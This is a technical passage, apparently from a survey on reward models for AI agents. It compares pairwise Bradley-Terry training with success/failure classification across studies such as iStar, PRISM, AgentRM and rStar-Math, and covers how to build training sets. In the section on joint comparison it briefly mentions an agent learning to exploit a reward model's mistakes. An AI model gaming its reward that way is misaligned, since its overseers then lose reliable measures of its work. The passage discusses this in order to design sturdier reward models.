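where $V(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the verifier, itself a language model, would write solution $y$ to problem $x$, $G$ is the same probability for the model it started from, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss is the Bradley-Terry loss on $\hat r$, with a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem in each pair.

The alternative to the DPO verifier was a classifier in the style of Cobbe and colleagues, trained on the same 48 solutions per problem. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the classifier did not make good use of more than four candidates. On MBPP, it did worse than the DPO verifier when there were more than 16 candidates.

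There are at least two differences besides the target. The classifier also had to learn to reproduce the solutions, through a language-modelling loss that the DPO verifier didn't have. And at test time, Hosseini and colleagues rank solutions by $V(y \mid x)$ alone, not by $\hat r$. Since

$$\log V(y \mid x) = \frac{\hat r(x,y)}{\beta} + \log G(y \mid x)$$

the ranking also favours solutions that the starting model found likely. This could be a useful signal of correctness that the classifier's output lacks. It could also favour short solutions, because each additional token lowers the probability of the whole. For agent trajectories, which vary a lot in length, that would be a serious problem.

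The classifier's failure beyond four candidates is also suspicious, because Cobbe and colleagues got large gains on the same kind of problems by choosing among 100 candidates with a verifier trained on success labels. Hosseini and colleagues trained their classifier with LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added weights, and it may have needed fuller training. Their result is a reason to consider DPO for training a verifier, but it's weak evidence about the effect of the loss alone.

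### Reading two trajectories together

So far, every pairwise model has scored its two attempts separately and compared the numbers. A model can also read both attempts in one input and output a single number $g(x,\tau_1,\tau_2)$, which is positive if it judges the first attempt better. The loss is

$$L_{\text{joint}} = -\log \sigma\bigl(g(x,\tau_1,\tau_2)\bigr)$$

when the first attempt is better, and the same with $-g$ when the second is. Nothing forces $g$ to be the difference between two scores.

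*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper about chat models, describes two reward model designs that both learn from pairs. It calls the design that scores each response separately "pointwise" and the one that reads both responses together "pairwise". A finding that pairwise beats pointwise in this sense isn't evidence against success/failure classifiers.

*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) presents a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters that learns three things at once from robot videos: how far a task has progressed at each frame, whether the task is complete, and which of two videos better fulfils the instruction. The model reads the two videos together to compare them. The team tested it against a version that gives each video a separate Bradley-Terry score, using videos from robots and scenes outside the training data.

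| Measure | Separate Bradley-Terry scores | Joint reading |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of rewards with time in successful videos | 0.862 | 0.945 |
| Ranking of attempts at the same task (Kendall's tau) | 0.325 | 0.643 |
| Average reward gap between successes and failures | 0.242 | 0.320 |

Kendall's tau is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Without ties, 0.325 means about 66% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.643 means about 82%. (The paper's text gives 0.655 instead of 0.643.) Both versions learn from pairs, but Liang and colleagues label the joint version "BCE", for binary cross-entropy, so a reader who sees only their table could think a success classifier had beaten pairwise training.

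Liang and colleagues attribute the gain to attention, the mechanism that lets a language model relate any part of its input to earlier parts. With both videos in the input, the model can compare them directly. A model that scores each video separately has to compress everything that might matter in any comparison into one number, without access to the other attempt. In the banana-chip example, one agent selected a flavour and the other skipped that step. A joint model could detect the omission by comparing the two videos, while a separate model would have to detect it from the second agent's video alone.

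However, the team ranked videos by the reward at the final frame, and Robometer predicts progress from one video at a time, so these rankings don't seem to come from joint comparisons at test time. Training on joint comparisons appears to have helped by improving what the shared network learned, so developers could train with joint comparisons and still score each attempt separately.

Another of their experiments supports this. A model trained only to predict progress, without failed videos, reached a Kendall's tau of 0.31. Training jointly on comparisons raised tau to 0.54, even though the only "worse" videos were rewound clips and videos of other tasks. Adding failed attempts to the comparisons raised it to 0.64. So comparisons can improve a model trained mainly on an absolute target.

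The same results also give some reason to doubt the Bradley-Terry version. Its tau of 0.325 is barely above the 0.31 for a model trained without comparisons, although it presumably had the failed videos too. Separate scoring may waste the information in robot videos, or the Bradley-Terry version may have trained badly, since Liang and colleagues didn't search extensively for good training settings. They also report only one result for each version.

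### The cost of comparing every pair

Joint reading takes a lot of compute if a developer also uses it to choose among attempts. Scoring N attempts separately takes N readings. Comparing every pair takes $N(N-1)/2$ readings of two attempts each, so the model processes $N-1$ times as many tokens. Compute increases by somewhat more than that, because attention computation grows faster than the length of the input.

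Several systems reduce the number of comparisons. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which ranks software agent trajectories that had the same outcome, pairs them as in a Swiss chess tournament, with a limited number of rounds and at most one comparison per trajectory in each round. *OpenDeepThink* (2026), which generates and improves solutions to programming problems, compares each candidate with four random others. A knockout tournament needs only $N-1$ comparisons to pick a single winner from $N$ attempts, but one wrong judgement can eliminate the best attempt. The table applies these methods to trajectories of 19,000 tokens, the average length of Pan and colleagues' successful programming trajectories.

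| Method | Readings for 8 attempts | Readings for 16 attempts | Tokens for 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 8 | 16 | 0.3 million |
| Knockout | 7 | 15 | 0.6 million |
| Four random opponents each | 16 | 32 | 1.2 million |
| Swiss rounds | 20 | 48 | 1.8 million |
| All pairs | 28 | 120 | 4.6 million |

Joint comparisons can also contradict each other. A model may rank A above B, B above C and C above A, which can't happen when each attempt is scored separately. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* and *OpenDeepThink* both resolve this by fitting a Bradley-Terry score to each attempt after the comparisons. They use Bradley-Terry to summarise a small tournament, not to train a reward model. The scores apply only to the attempts in that tournament, so a new attempt needs new comparisons and a single attempt can't be scored.

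The order of the two attempts in the input can also influence the result. *OpenDeepThink* randomises the order. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *ReinDriveGen*, a system that generates driving videos, compute the comparison in both orders and use

$$P(\text{1 beats 2}) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{g_{12} - g_{21}}{2}\right)$$

so that swapping the two inputs always gives the opposite answer. For long trajectories, this would double the cost. It's cheap in their system because a shared network processes each image once, and only a small network compares the resulting vectors. Agent developers could use the same compromise, but the large network would then lose the ability to compare two attempts step by step.

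To train their video generator, Zhang and colleagues generate 16 candidates, compare all 120 pairs and reward each candidate by the share of comparisons it wins. A win counts only if the model making the comparison is at least 85% confident. They argue that when candidates are scored separately, reinforcement learning can turn negligible differences into misleading rewards. The threshold removes many of these differences, but it also discards weak evidence that might be correct.

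*CharacterFlywheel* reduces computation by using a model that scores each response separately for reinforcement learning, where the reward model has to judge many responses. It then evaluates the result with both that model and one that judges responses jointly. An agent that has learned to exploit the separate scorer's mistakes may not be able to exploit the joint model as easily.

### Three reward models without a pairwise loss

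Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRM*, ran one of the broadest tests of reward models for agents, covering nine tasks that include web shopping, household chores, text games and tool use. They compared three approaches, none of which uses a pairwise loss:

- The "explicit" model learns from a tree search. A program tries many continuations from each state the agent reaches and averages their outcomes, and the model predicts that average. Its loss is the mean squared error.
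- The "implicit" model uses the same kind of log-probability ratio as V-STaR's verifier. It fits this ratio to the final reward of a complete trajectory, also with mean squared error.
- The third approach has no training. An LLM judge receives the candidate trajectories and an instruction to select the best.

The agent was Llama-3-8B, and each method chose among five attempts. Without a reward model, greedy decoding averaged 52.7 over the nine tasks. The explicit model raised the average to 61.5 and the implicit model to 54.7, while the judge's choices averaged 52.1.

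The explicit and implicit models differ in their labels, training data and scoring method, so the 6.8-point gap between them can't be attributed to any one of these differences and isn't evidence for or against pairwise training. A fair test would be to train a pairwise model on the values from the same search trees.

Even so, the results help to interpret ARMAP, because ScienceWorld was one of the three tasks, out of nine, that supplied the training data. In ARMAP's experiment, a classifier trained on single ScienceWorld trajectories probably did worse than random selection with the strongest agent. Xia and colleagues also trained their explicit model on single examples, but it raised the ScienceWorld score from 48.5 to 50.1, and from 66.6 to 76.1 with an agent fine-tuned on expert trajectories and a different version of the test. An absolute target can therefore work on ScienceWorld. The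 explicit model learned from real attempts and partial credit, whereas ARMAP's classifier learned from synthetic failures and success-or-failure labels. Either difference might explain the better result.

The implicit model was less reliable. It reached 70.6 with the fine-tuned agent but only 35.4 with the original one, well below greedy decoding.

Xia and colleagues also trained a separate explicit model on each of the three training tasks. The one trained on ALFWorld, a simulated household, generally did worse on other tasks. Xia and colleagues suggest this is because ALFWorld gives only success or failure, while the other two environments give partial credit. If they're right, the detail in the labels may matter as much as the choice of loss.

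### Comparisons against numerical rewards

Christiano and colleagues also trained reward models in their robot and Atari experiments on each clip's true total reward instead of comparisons between clips. They used a squared loss to train the model to predict this total. A program supplied both kinds of label, so neither contained human error.

On the robot tasks, training on comparisons worked much better than training on numerical rewards, even though a numerical reward contains more information than a judgment of which of two clips is better. Christiano and colleagues think this is because the size of the rewards varies a great deal, which makes them hard to predict. On Atari, neither method was consistently better. There they had clipped the rewards so that the model effectively predicted only their sign, which removes this difficulty.

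These experiments have little bearing on task offsets, because each reward model learned a single task. The clips in a pair also usually started from different situations, so they weren't attempts at the same problem. The experiments do show agent developers that regression on raw rewards can fail when the rewards vary in scale. Rescaling the rewards may fix this. A success/failure classifier doesn't have this problem, because its labels are always 0 or 1.

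### The evidence so far

No published 2026 study of software or web agents seems to compare success/failure classification with pairwise training by changing only the loss. The closest is *VeruSteer* (2026), which describes a system for repairing computer-checked proofs about programs. It trains a small model to choose which type of error to repair next, using both a pairwise loss on whole repair trajectories and a cross-entropy loss.

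Removing the pairwise loss lowered the results from 12 to 10 out of 14 on one measure and from 9 to 7 out of 11 on another. Removing the cross-entropy loss lowered the second result from 9 to 5. The cross-entropy loss trains the model to imitate the choices in the better trajectory rather than predict success, so these results do not compare pairwise training with success/failure classification. The differences are also small, at two to four cases.

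The table lists the comparisons roughly in order of how well they isolate the loss, and includes ARMAP.

| Study | Task | Held fixed | Other differences or doubts | Better target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Short Python programs | Programs, labels, base model | Single programs, not trajectories | Pairwise |
| Guo and colleagues | Competition mathematics | Training problems, model design, settings | Stopping rule may favour classification | About level (classification ahead by 0.5 points) |
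| Chen and colleagues, ARMAP | ScienceWorld | Trajectories, labels | Classifier possibly badly trained | Pairwise |
| Hosseini and colleagues | Word problems, short Python programs | Solutions, labels | Extra loss for the classifier, different kind of score | Pairwise |
| Christiano and colleagues | Simulated robots | Agent training, source of labels | Regression on rewards, not classification | Pairwise |
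| Christiano and colleagues | Atari games | Agent training, source of labels | Regression on clipped rewards | No consistent winner |
| *VeruSteer* | Proof repair | Rest of the system | Cross-entropy imitates choices | Both losses together |
| Liang and colleagues | Robot videos | Base model, test videos | Both versions pairwise | Joint reading over separate scores |
| Xia and colleagues | Nine agent tasks | Agent, number of attempts | No pairwise loss; labels and data differ | Regression on search values |

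## Scoring single steps instead of whole trajectories

Most of the reward models compared so far score an attempt once, after it has ended. That is enough for best-of-N selection, but it gives a training algorithm little information about which actions to encourage. In the banana-chip example, both agents began with the same search. An algorithm that uses only the final reward makes this search more likely after the good purchase and less likely after the bad one. It also gives the final "Buy" click as much credit as the choice of the right product. These effects average out over many attempts, but longer trajectories need more attempts. Tree search also needs step scores, because the program has to choose between attempts that haven't ended yet.

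A process reward model scores each step. A step is usually a line or paragraph of the solution in mathematics, and one action with the reasoning before it for an agent. The most direct way to train one is to label every step right or wrong and apply the classification loss at the end of each step. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes this per-step cross-entropy as the common choice for binary labels.

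The labels take a lot of expert time or computation to produce, though. Human experts can write them, or a program can run several continuations from each step and count how many succeed. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* that labelling a ten-step solution with eight continuations per step takes 80 runs.

Pairwise training on single steps compares two candidate steps that follow the same history, so the task offset and the quality of the earlier steps cancel. But the loss doesn't make scores comparable between different points in an attempt, or between branches with different histories. A search that keeps the best partial attempts from several branches needs scores that are comparable across those branches.

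### Step rewards without step labels

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, present iStar, which learns step rewards from labels on whole trajectories. Its reward model is a second language model, $\pi_\phi$, which usually starts as a copy of the agent. The reward for action $a_t$ after history $h_t$ is

$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

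Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the agent that produced the attempts, and $\beta$ is a constant set to 0.05. An action gets a positive reward if the second model gives it a higher probability than the agent did.

This formula follows from a standard result in reinforcement learning. Let $R(x,\tau)$ be the quality of trajectory $\tau$ on task $x$. Suppose an agent maximises $R$ but pays a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from $\pi_{\text{old}}$. The best agent is then

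$$\pi^*(\tau \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(\tau \mid x)\, e^{R(x,\tau)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the quality gives

$$R(x,\tau) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(\tau \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\tau \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term depends only on the task, so it is a task offset and cancels in a matched pair. Liu and colleagues can therefore use the log ratio as the score and fit it with the Bradley-Terry loss:

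$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(\tau^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\tau^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(\tau^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\tau^- \mid x)}\right)$$

This is the DPO loss, which V-STaR also uses, applied to trajectories. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of the agent's actions and the environment's responses. The responses have the same probability in the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel, and the logarithm turns the remaining product into a sum:

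$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(\tau \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\tau \mid x)} = \sum_t r_t$$

So training on pairs of whole trajectories produces a reward for every step. The table illustrates this for the banana chips example with invented probabilities.

| Attempt | Action | Agent's probability | Reward model's probability | Step reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Search | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Right | Open the matching product | 0.3 | 0.6 | +0.035 |
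| Right | Select flavour and pack size | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.024 |
| Right | Buy | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Wrong | Search | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Wrong | Open the top result | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.035 |
| Wrong | Buy without selecting options | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.046 |

The step rewards add up to 0.058 for the right purchase and −0.080 for the wrong one, so the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.139) = 0.626$.

### How far to trust the step rewards

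The loss depends only on the sum of the step rewards in each trajectory, so moving some reward from the flavour selection to the final click would leave the loss on this pair unchanged. Liu and colleagues prove that their loss is equivalent to a Bradley-Terry model with a reward for each step, but the equivalence doesn't guarantee that each step gets the credit it deserves.

Yuan and colleagues prove a property that partly fills this gap. Take the rewards of the first $t$ steps and add them up. The result equals

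$$\beta \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\hat R/\beta}\right]$$

where $\hat R$ is the model's score for the whole attempt, and the average covers every way the reference model (the one in the denominator) might finish it. So if the model scores all possible completions correctly, its partial sums also have a clear meaning. They lie between the average and the highest score among the completions, and a small $\beta$ moves them towards the highest. If two equally likely completions score 1 and 0, the partial sum is 0.62 with $\beta = 1$ and 0.97 with $\beta = 0.05$. At the lower setting, a step that leaves one good way to finish is worth almost as much as a step that guarantees success.

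In practice, training covers only a few completions of each task. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* that this leaves the credit for single steps "weakly identified", because many ways of dividing the reward fit the same outcomes. They warn that the model may learn to reward formatting that happens to accompany success. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) add in *rePIRL* that if the only label is whether the final answer was right, the method just distributes that outcome over the steps and can't learn other qualities of a step, such as concision.

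### iStar and PRIME on WebShop

PRIME (Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards) fits a similar log ratio to success labels. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PRIME computes a reward for every token and updates its reward model on the agent's latest attempts, using binary cross-entropy with the sum of the token rewards as the score.

Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter agent on WebShop with each method, combining iStar with RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each attempt's reward with the average for the other attempts at the same task. Over three runs, success averaged 86.5 ± 2.8% with iStar, 81.5 ± 1.8% with PRIME and 77.4 ± 1.1% with RLOO alone. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the 5.0-point gap between iStar and PRIME is about 2.6 standard errors. With only three runs each, this suggests that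 iStar is better but doesn't establish it. iStar also did better in a single run with a 1.5-billion-parameter agent, with 80.5% success against 74.2% for PRIME.

But iStar and PRIME differ in more than the loss. iStar gives one reward to each whole action, including the reasoning before it, while PRIME rewards each token separately. Liu and colleagues attribute PRIME's unstable training to token rewards, which they say add noise that grows with the length of the trajectory. One of their ablations tests this by giving iStar token rewards, which leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged because the token rewards add up to the same total. The table shows WebShop success rates for the combinations they tried.

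| Loss | Token rewards | Step rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on success labels | 81.5 (PRIME, three runs) | Not tested |
| Bradley-Terry on pairs | 82.0 (one run) | 86.5 (three runs), 89.1 (the ablation's single run) |

With token rewards, the two losses are half a point apart. Switching from token to step rewards within iStar adds 7.1 points in the ablation and 3.9 on VisualSokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. So most of iStar's lead over PRIME probably comes from rewarding steps instead of tokens. Testing the missing combination, step rewards with cross-entropy, would take little compute and would show whether the loss matters too.

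How the algorithm uses the step rewards matters about as much. iStar normalises step rewards and outcome rewards separately, then combines them. When Liu and colleagues added the two before normalising, the success rate fell from 89.1% to 81.3%.

Liu and colleagues also criticise PRIME's cross-entropy loss because it needs a binary outcome, whereas pairs can come from any ranking. Their example is SOTOPIA, a set of simulated conversations that GPT-4o grades from 0 to 10. However, they build their own SOTOPIA pairs by treating scores above 6 as positive, and a classifier could use the same cutoff. The gains they report as "14%" and "48%" on hard conversations are 0.14 and 0.48 points on the ten-point scale, or relative gains of about 2% and 7%.

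### The same log ratio with both losses

Two papers on mathematics problems isolate the effect of the loss better. Yuan and colleagues sampled eight solutions to each of 33,000 problems and trained the same log-ratio model with different losses. For best-of-N selection on 500 competition problems, with solutions from three language models, they scored each solution by its lowest step reward. Averaged over nine settings, the selected solution was correct for 50.4% of problems with DPO and 48.4% with cross-entropy. Balancing the numbers of correct and incorrect solutions to each problem raised the cross-entropy result to 49.0%, but balancing them only across the whole dataset lowered it to 47.8%.

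Balancing labels within each problem is particularly helpful for log ratios. On attempts sampled from the reference model, the average log ratio can't be above zero, because the reward model can't make every attempt more likely at once. If an agent solves an easy task 90% of the time and nothing distinguishes its attempts, a classifier should give each attempt log-odds of 2.2, which a log ratio can't do. The pairwise loss avoids this problem because adding the same constant to all of a task's scores doesn't change the loss, and balanced labels avoid it by bringing the success rate down to 50%.

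Gao and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They kept one correct and one incorrect solution per problem, so the labels were balanced from the start. Across four base models, best-of-N selection solved an average of 25.2% of problems with DPO and 25.1% with cross-entropy.

They also updated a reward model during reinforcement learning, where easy tasks produce mostly successes. With a plain cross-entropy loss on these unbalanced attempts, the reward model's accuracy soon fell towards chance. Training stayed stable when they added the log-odds of each task's success rate to the score inside the loss, which directly supplies the missing task offset. Giving rare outcomes more weight also kept training stable.

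Pairwise training has a drawback here too. With only two solutions per problem, many problems had no matched pair, so Yuan and colleagues' DPO model was undertrained. Cross-entropy still worked with one solution per problem, which could be reason enough to choose it for an agent whose attempts cost several dollars each.

Training directly on unfinished attempts mattered more than the choice of loss. Gao and colleagues labelled every partial solution with its final outcome and trained the log ratio to predict that label, much as Cobbe and colleagues' verifier predicted the final label after every token. Gao and colleagues tested their models on ProcessBench, where a model has to find the first wrong step in a solution. The benchmark's F1 score combines accuracy on flawed and on correct solutions. Averaged over the four base models, F1 was 32.4 with DPO on whole solutions, 31.4 with cross-entropy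 on whole solutions and 39.3 with labels on every partial solution. The model trained on partial solutions also normalised scores by length and required a margin between successes and failures, so the labels may not account for all of the improvement.

Even this model scores single tokens poorly. In 2,500 tests, the change in its score after one more token had a correlation of only 0.02 with whether the continuation succeeded. A weak correlation is expected, since one token rarely determines whether a long solution succeeds, but this result is another reason to score whole actions.

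### PRISM and wrong steps with high scores

Labels for single steps have a different kind of imbalance. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) examines PRM800K, a public dataset of mathematics solutions with a label for each step. In it, 73.1% of the steps are correct, but only 14.2% of the solutions are correct throughout, because one wrong step is enough to rule a solution out. Even if each step had an independent 73.1% chance of being correct, a six-step solution would be correct throughout only about 15% of the time.

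Agrawal and colleagues argue that classifiers trained on such data accept steps too readily. Their starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, accepts 95% of correct steps on the PRMBench benchmark, but it also accepts 69.3% of wrong ones (its false-positive rate).

The PRISM method continues training this model with the Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of steps that share a history. The existing labels yield about 26,000 pairs. To get more, PRISM takes a later step from the same solution and treats it as a wrong choice for the current step. For example, if a step gives the roots of a quadratic equation before the equation has been simplified, the roots may be correct, but they don't follow from the work so far. This raises the total to about 220,000 pairs. PRISM then discards pairs that the model orders wrongly and trains on the rest from easy to hard.

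PRISM's method of labelling a later step as a mistake when it is taken too early would suit some agent tasks. For example, an agent should choose a flavour before clicking "Buy", and the agent in the $85 purchase didn't. But many actions can come in either order. If the recorded attempt chose the flavour before the pack size, PRISM would label choosing the pack size first as a mistake. Agent developers would need to filter out such pairs.

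The full recipe lowered the false-positive rate from 69.3% to 47.1%, but it also raised the share of correct steps the model rejected from 4.3% to 12.7%. Ordinary classification on the enlarged dataset lowered the false-positive rate only to 67.0%, but that run had no easy-to-hard ordering, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

A separate experiment is closer to one. Agrawal and colleagues fine-tuned the same model with each loss on identical correct and wrong steps, and measured these false-positive rates:

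| Model | Wrong steps accepted | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9,109 | 69.3% |
| Classification | 8,836 | 67.3% |
| Pairwise | 8,112 | 61.8% |

The test has about 13,000 wrong steps, so the 5.5-point gap between the losses is far too large to be sampling noise. The gap is also much smaller than the 22-point drop from the full recipe, so most of PRISM's improvement comes from the extra pairs and the training order, or from their combination with the loss.

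Even this test leaves some doubt, because a false-positive rate depends on the cutoff for accepting a step. A model can lower the rate by giving every step a lower score without changing how the steps rank. Agrawal and colleagues don't report how many correct steps each model rejected in this experiment. For the full recipe, they show a better trade-off between accepting wrong steps and rejecting correct ones than the starting model has over a range of cutoffs, so at least part of that improvement is real.

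By the third stage of training, F1 on ProcessBench had risen slightly for school-level word problems (81.8 to 82.4), barely changed for MATH (77.2 to 77.0) and fallen for olympiad problems (66.7 to 64.8). When used as a reward for reinforcement learning, PRISM raised a small model's accuracy on school-level problems from 31.2% to 42.5%, but slightly lowered accuracy on two of the other five benchmarks.

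### The ceiling from false positives

Agrawal and colleagues also prove a theorem about why false positives matter. Suppose a reward model only accepts or rejects whole attempts, and best-of-N selection picks at random among the accepted ones. Let $p$ be the share of attempts that are correct and $\alpha$ the false-positive rate. If the model accepts every correct attempt, accuracy for large N approaches

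$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,\alpha}$$

The formula gives the share of accepted attempts that are correct. With $p = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the model accepts all 20 correct attempts out of 100 and 40 of the 80 wrong ones. Accuracy can't rise above 20/60, or 33%, however many attempts the agent makes. Reducing $\alpha$ to 0.1 raises this limit to 20/28, or 71%.

If the model makes only false negatives, meaning that it sometimes rejects correct attempts but never accepts wrong ones, accuracy still approaches 100%, but the developer needs more attempts. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that false negatives only slow the search, while false positives limit its final accuracy.

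That conclusion holds only if the model makes just one kind of error. When it makes both, false negatives also lower the ceiling. In the example with $\alpha = 0.1$, if the model also rejects half the correct attempts, it accepts 10 correct and 8 wrong ones, and the ceiling falls from 71% to 56%. This matters for PRISM, which reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

For a rough estimate of the combined effect, suppose every attempt has ten steps, 20% of attempts are correct, and each failed attempt contains one wrong step. Suppose also that the reward model's errors are independent and that it accepts an attempt only if it accepts all ten steps. PRISM's error rates would then raise the ceiling from 26% to 32%. But PRISM would accept only 26% of the correct attempts, compared with 65% for the starting model, so it would need more attempts to get near its ceiling.

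The theorem also doesn't directly apply to reward models with graded scores. When N is large, only the highest scores matter. A model could accept many wrong attempts at a cutoff of 0.5 and still give its highest scores only to correct ones. It could also have a low false-positive rate but give its highest score to a wrong attempt.

### rStar-Math and pairs from a tree search

PRISM's original pairs depend on human labels. *rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gets step pairs from a tree search instead. A language model proposes several next steps for a mathematics problem, and the search explores many ways to finish. Each step gets a Q-value, an estimate of its quality that rises when paths through it reach the right answer and falls when they don't.

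At each point, Guan and colleagues take the two candidates with the highest Q-values, which must lead to a correct answer, and the two with the lowest, which must lead to a wrong one. They pair each high candidate with each low one and train the step model on the four pairs, which share a history, using the Bradley-Terry loss. For the final step, they compare whole solutions because the same history rarely leads to different answers.

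Guan and colleagues use pairs because Q-values are too noisy to be good regression targets. If half of all continuations from a step succeed, an estimate from eight continuations has a standard error of 0.18, so much of what a regression model fits is noise. The same estimates can still reliably separate a step that usually succeeds from one that usually fails. They report that the pairwise step model was more effective than both a model trained on Q-values and one that scored only complete solutions.

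This is evidence for using pairs over regression on noisy numbers, but it is weaker evidence for pairs over classification, because selecting the extremes removes the ambiguous steps in the middle, which would help a classifier too. A fairer test would train a classifier on the same steps, with the high ones labeled 1 and the low ones labeled 0.

Pairs can also come from steps at different points. *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (2024) trains a model to rank Q-values, which accounts for how the steps of a solution depend on each other. It also shows that step classification is a special case of its framework.

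The main obstacle to using rStar-Math's method for agents is returning to the same point in an attempt. A mathematics solution is only text, so a program can restart it from any line. To compare two agent actions after the same history, a developer has to restore the website, files or database to their earlier state. This is practical in WebShop or a software sandbox but often impossible on a live website. Waiting for two ordinary attempts to share a long history doesn't work well either, since attempts usually diverge after a few actions. iStar is easier to use where the state can't be restored because it needs only whole attempts at the same task, but its step rewards are less certain.

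## Building the training set and running the training

Both kinds of training start with several attempts at each task, each with a result from the outcome check. A classifier needs a reasonable balance of successes and failures across the whole dataset, while a pairwise model needs tasks with at least one of each. Such tasks can be scarce when the agent rarely succeeds.

### Sampling the attempts

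At least some of the training trajectories should come from the agent that the reward model will score. Pan and colleagues used 443 successful trajectories from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 875 from their own fine-tuned agent. When the reward model was trained on both sets and picked one of eight attempts at each test issue, its picks solved 27% of the issues. When it was trained only on the GPT-4o and Claude trajectories, the rate levelled off at around 22%, barely above the agent's 20.6% with a single attempt. Training only on the agent's own trajectories also improved results less than training on both.

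Low success rates make matched pairs hard to collect. Of 6,048 attempts by GPT-4o and Claude, 491 succeeded, and these covered only 294 of the 2,438 tasks. A length limit of 32,000 tokens then cut the 491 to 443. At most 294 tasks could therefore have supplied matched pairs from these attempts, while a classifier could have used every attempt. A developer who wants pairs can save money by making a few attempts at every task first, then spending the rest of the budget on tasks with at least one success.

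### Balancing the classes for a classifier

Pan and colleagues combined their 1,318 successes with 1,318 failures, drawn at random from the same two sources in matching numbers. Balancing stops the many failures from dominating the loss, but it also inflates the predicted probability of success. If 8% of attempts succeed in practice and half succeed in the training set, a classifier's log-odds are too high by about $\log(0.92/0.08) = 2.4$. Subtracting that constant corrects the probabilities without changing which attempt scores highest.

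A more serious problem is that successes and failures are balanced across the whole dataset but not within each task. The moto project accounts for 32% of the 491 successes, while pandas accounts for only 14%, though it supplies nearly a third of the tasks. Unless the failures have the same mix of projects, a classifier can lower its loss by using the project to predict success, which doesn't help it choose between attempts at the same issue.

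Keeping equal numbers of successes and failures for each task removes this shortcut. This helped in Yuan and colleagues' mathematics experiments, while balancing only across the whole dataset hurt slightly. But balancing each task also drops every task whose attempts all succeeded or all failed, so the classifier loses one of its advantages over pairwise training. For a second kind of agent, Pan and colleagues took the simpler step of keeping at most two successes per task, so that easy tasks wouldn't dominate the dataset.

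### Matching and weighting pairs

For the pairwise target, the developer pairs successes with failures at the same task and then has only to choose how much weight each pair gets. In the earlier example with ten attempts per task, task B's five successes gave 25 pairs, and task C's nine successes gave 9. The table shows how three weighting rules divide the total weight.

| Rule | Task B | Task C | Each failure at B | The only failure at C |
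|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair counts equally | 74% | 26% | 15% | 26% |
| Every task counts equally | 50% | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| Each attempt joins at most one pair | 83% | 17% | 17% | 17% |

Weighting tasks equally stops those with an even split of successes and failures from dominating, but half of the training signal then depends on one label. Using each attempt in only one pair spreads the influence evenly across failures, but task B then supplies five of the six pairs. Equal task weights are probably the best default, provided that someone checks the label of any attempt that is its task's only success or only failure.

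Graded or judged attempts produce many more pairs, some of them redundant. If A beats B and B beats C, pairing A with C adds nothing new. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) trained reward models on scientists' ratings of research hypotheses and found that including such pairs caused strong overfitting, with accuracy near 90% on training pairs and below 60% on test pairs. Success labels never create these chains, because no attempt wins one pair and loses another.

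*Aligning Agents via Planning* describes a useful way to build pairs from graded attempts. Three LLM judges rate each trajectory from 1 to 5, and the median is its grade. The dataset mixes close pairs, whose grades differ by one point, with clearer pairs, whose grades differ by two or more. It controls for length and for the share of text that comes from tools, so that neither reveals which trajectory is better. A separate judge then compares the two trajectories directly, and the dataset keeps only pairs with a consistent preference direction.

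### Tasks where every attempt has the same outcome

The simplest treatment of an all-fail or all-pass task is to leave it out. It is tempting to record its pairs as ties instead. *WebGPT* (2021), which trained a model to answer questions with a web browser, split the label evenly between tied answers, as Christiano and colleagues did. This turns the pairwise loss into

$$-\tfrac12\log\sigma(s_1-s_2)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(s_2-s_1)$$

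which is smallest when the two scores are equal.

That makes sense when a human judge considers two answers equally good. Two failed attempts are another matter, since one may have been much closer to success. If attempts with success probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ count as ties whenever their outcomes match, the average label for the first attempt is

$$p_1(1-p_2)+\tfrac12\bigl[p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\bigr]=\frac{1+p_1-p_2}{2}$$

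With ties included, the loss again depends on task difficulty, because the gap the model learns between two attempts depends on the difference in their success probabilities. For attempts with $r=1$ and $r=0$, the gap should be 1 on every task, but the fitted gap is 0.47 on a task with offset 0 and 0.14 on a hard task with offset −3.

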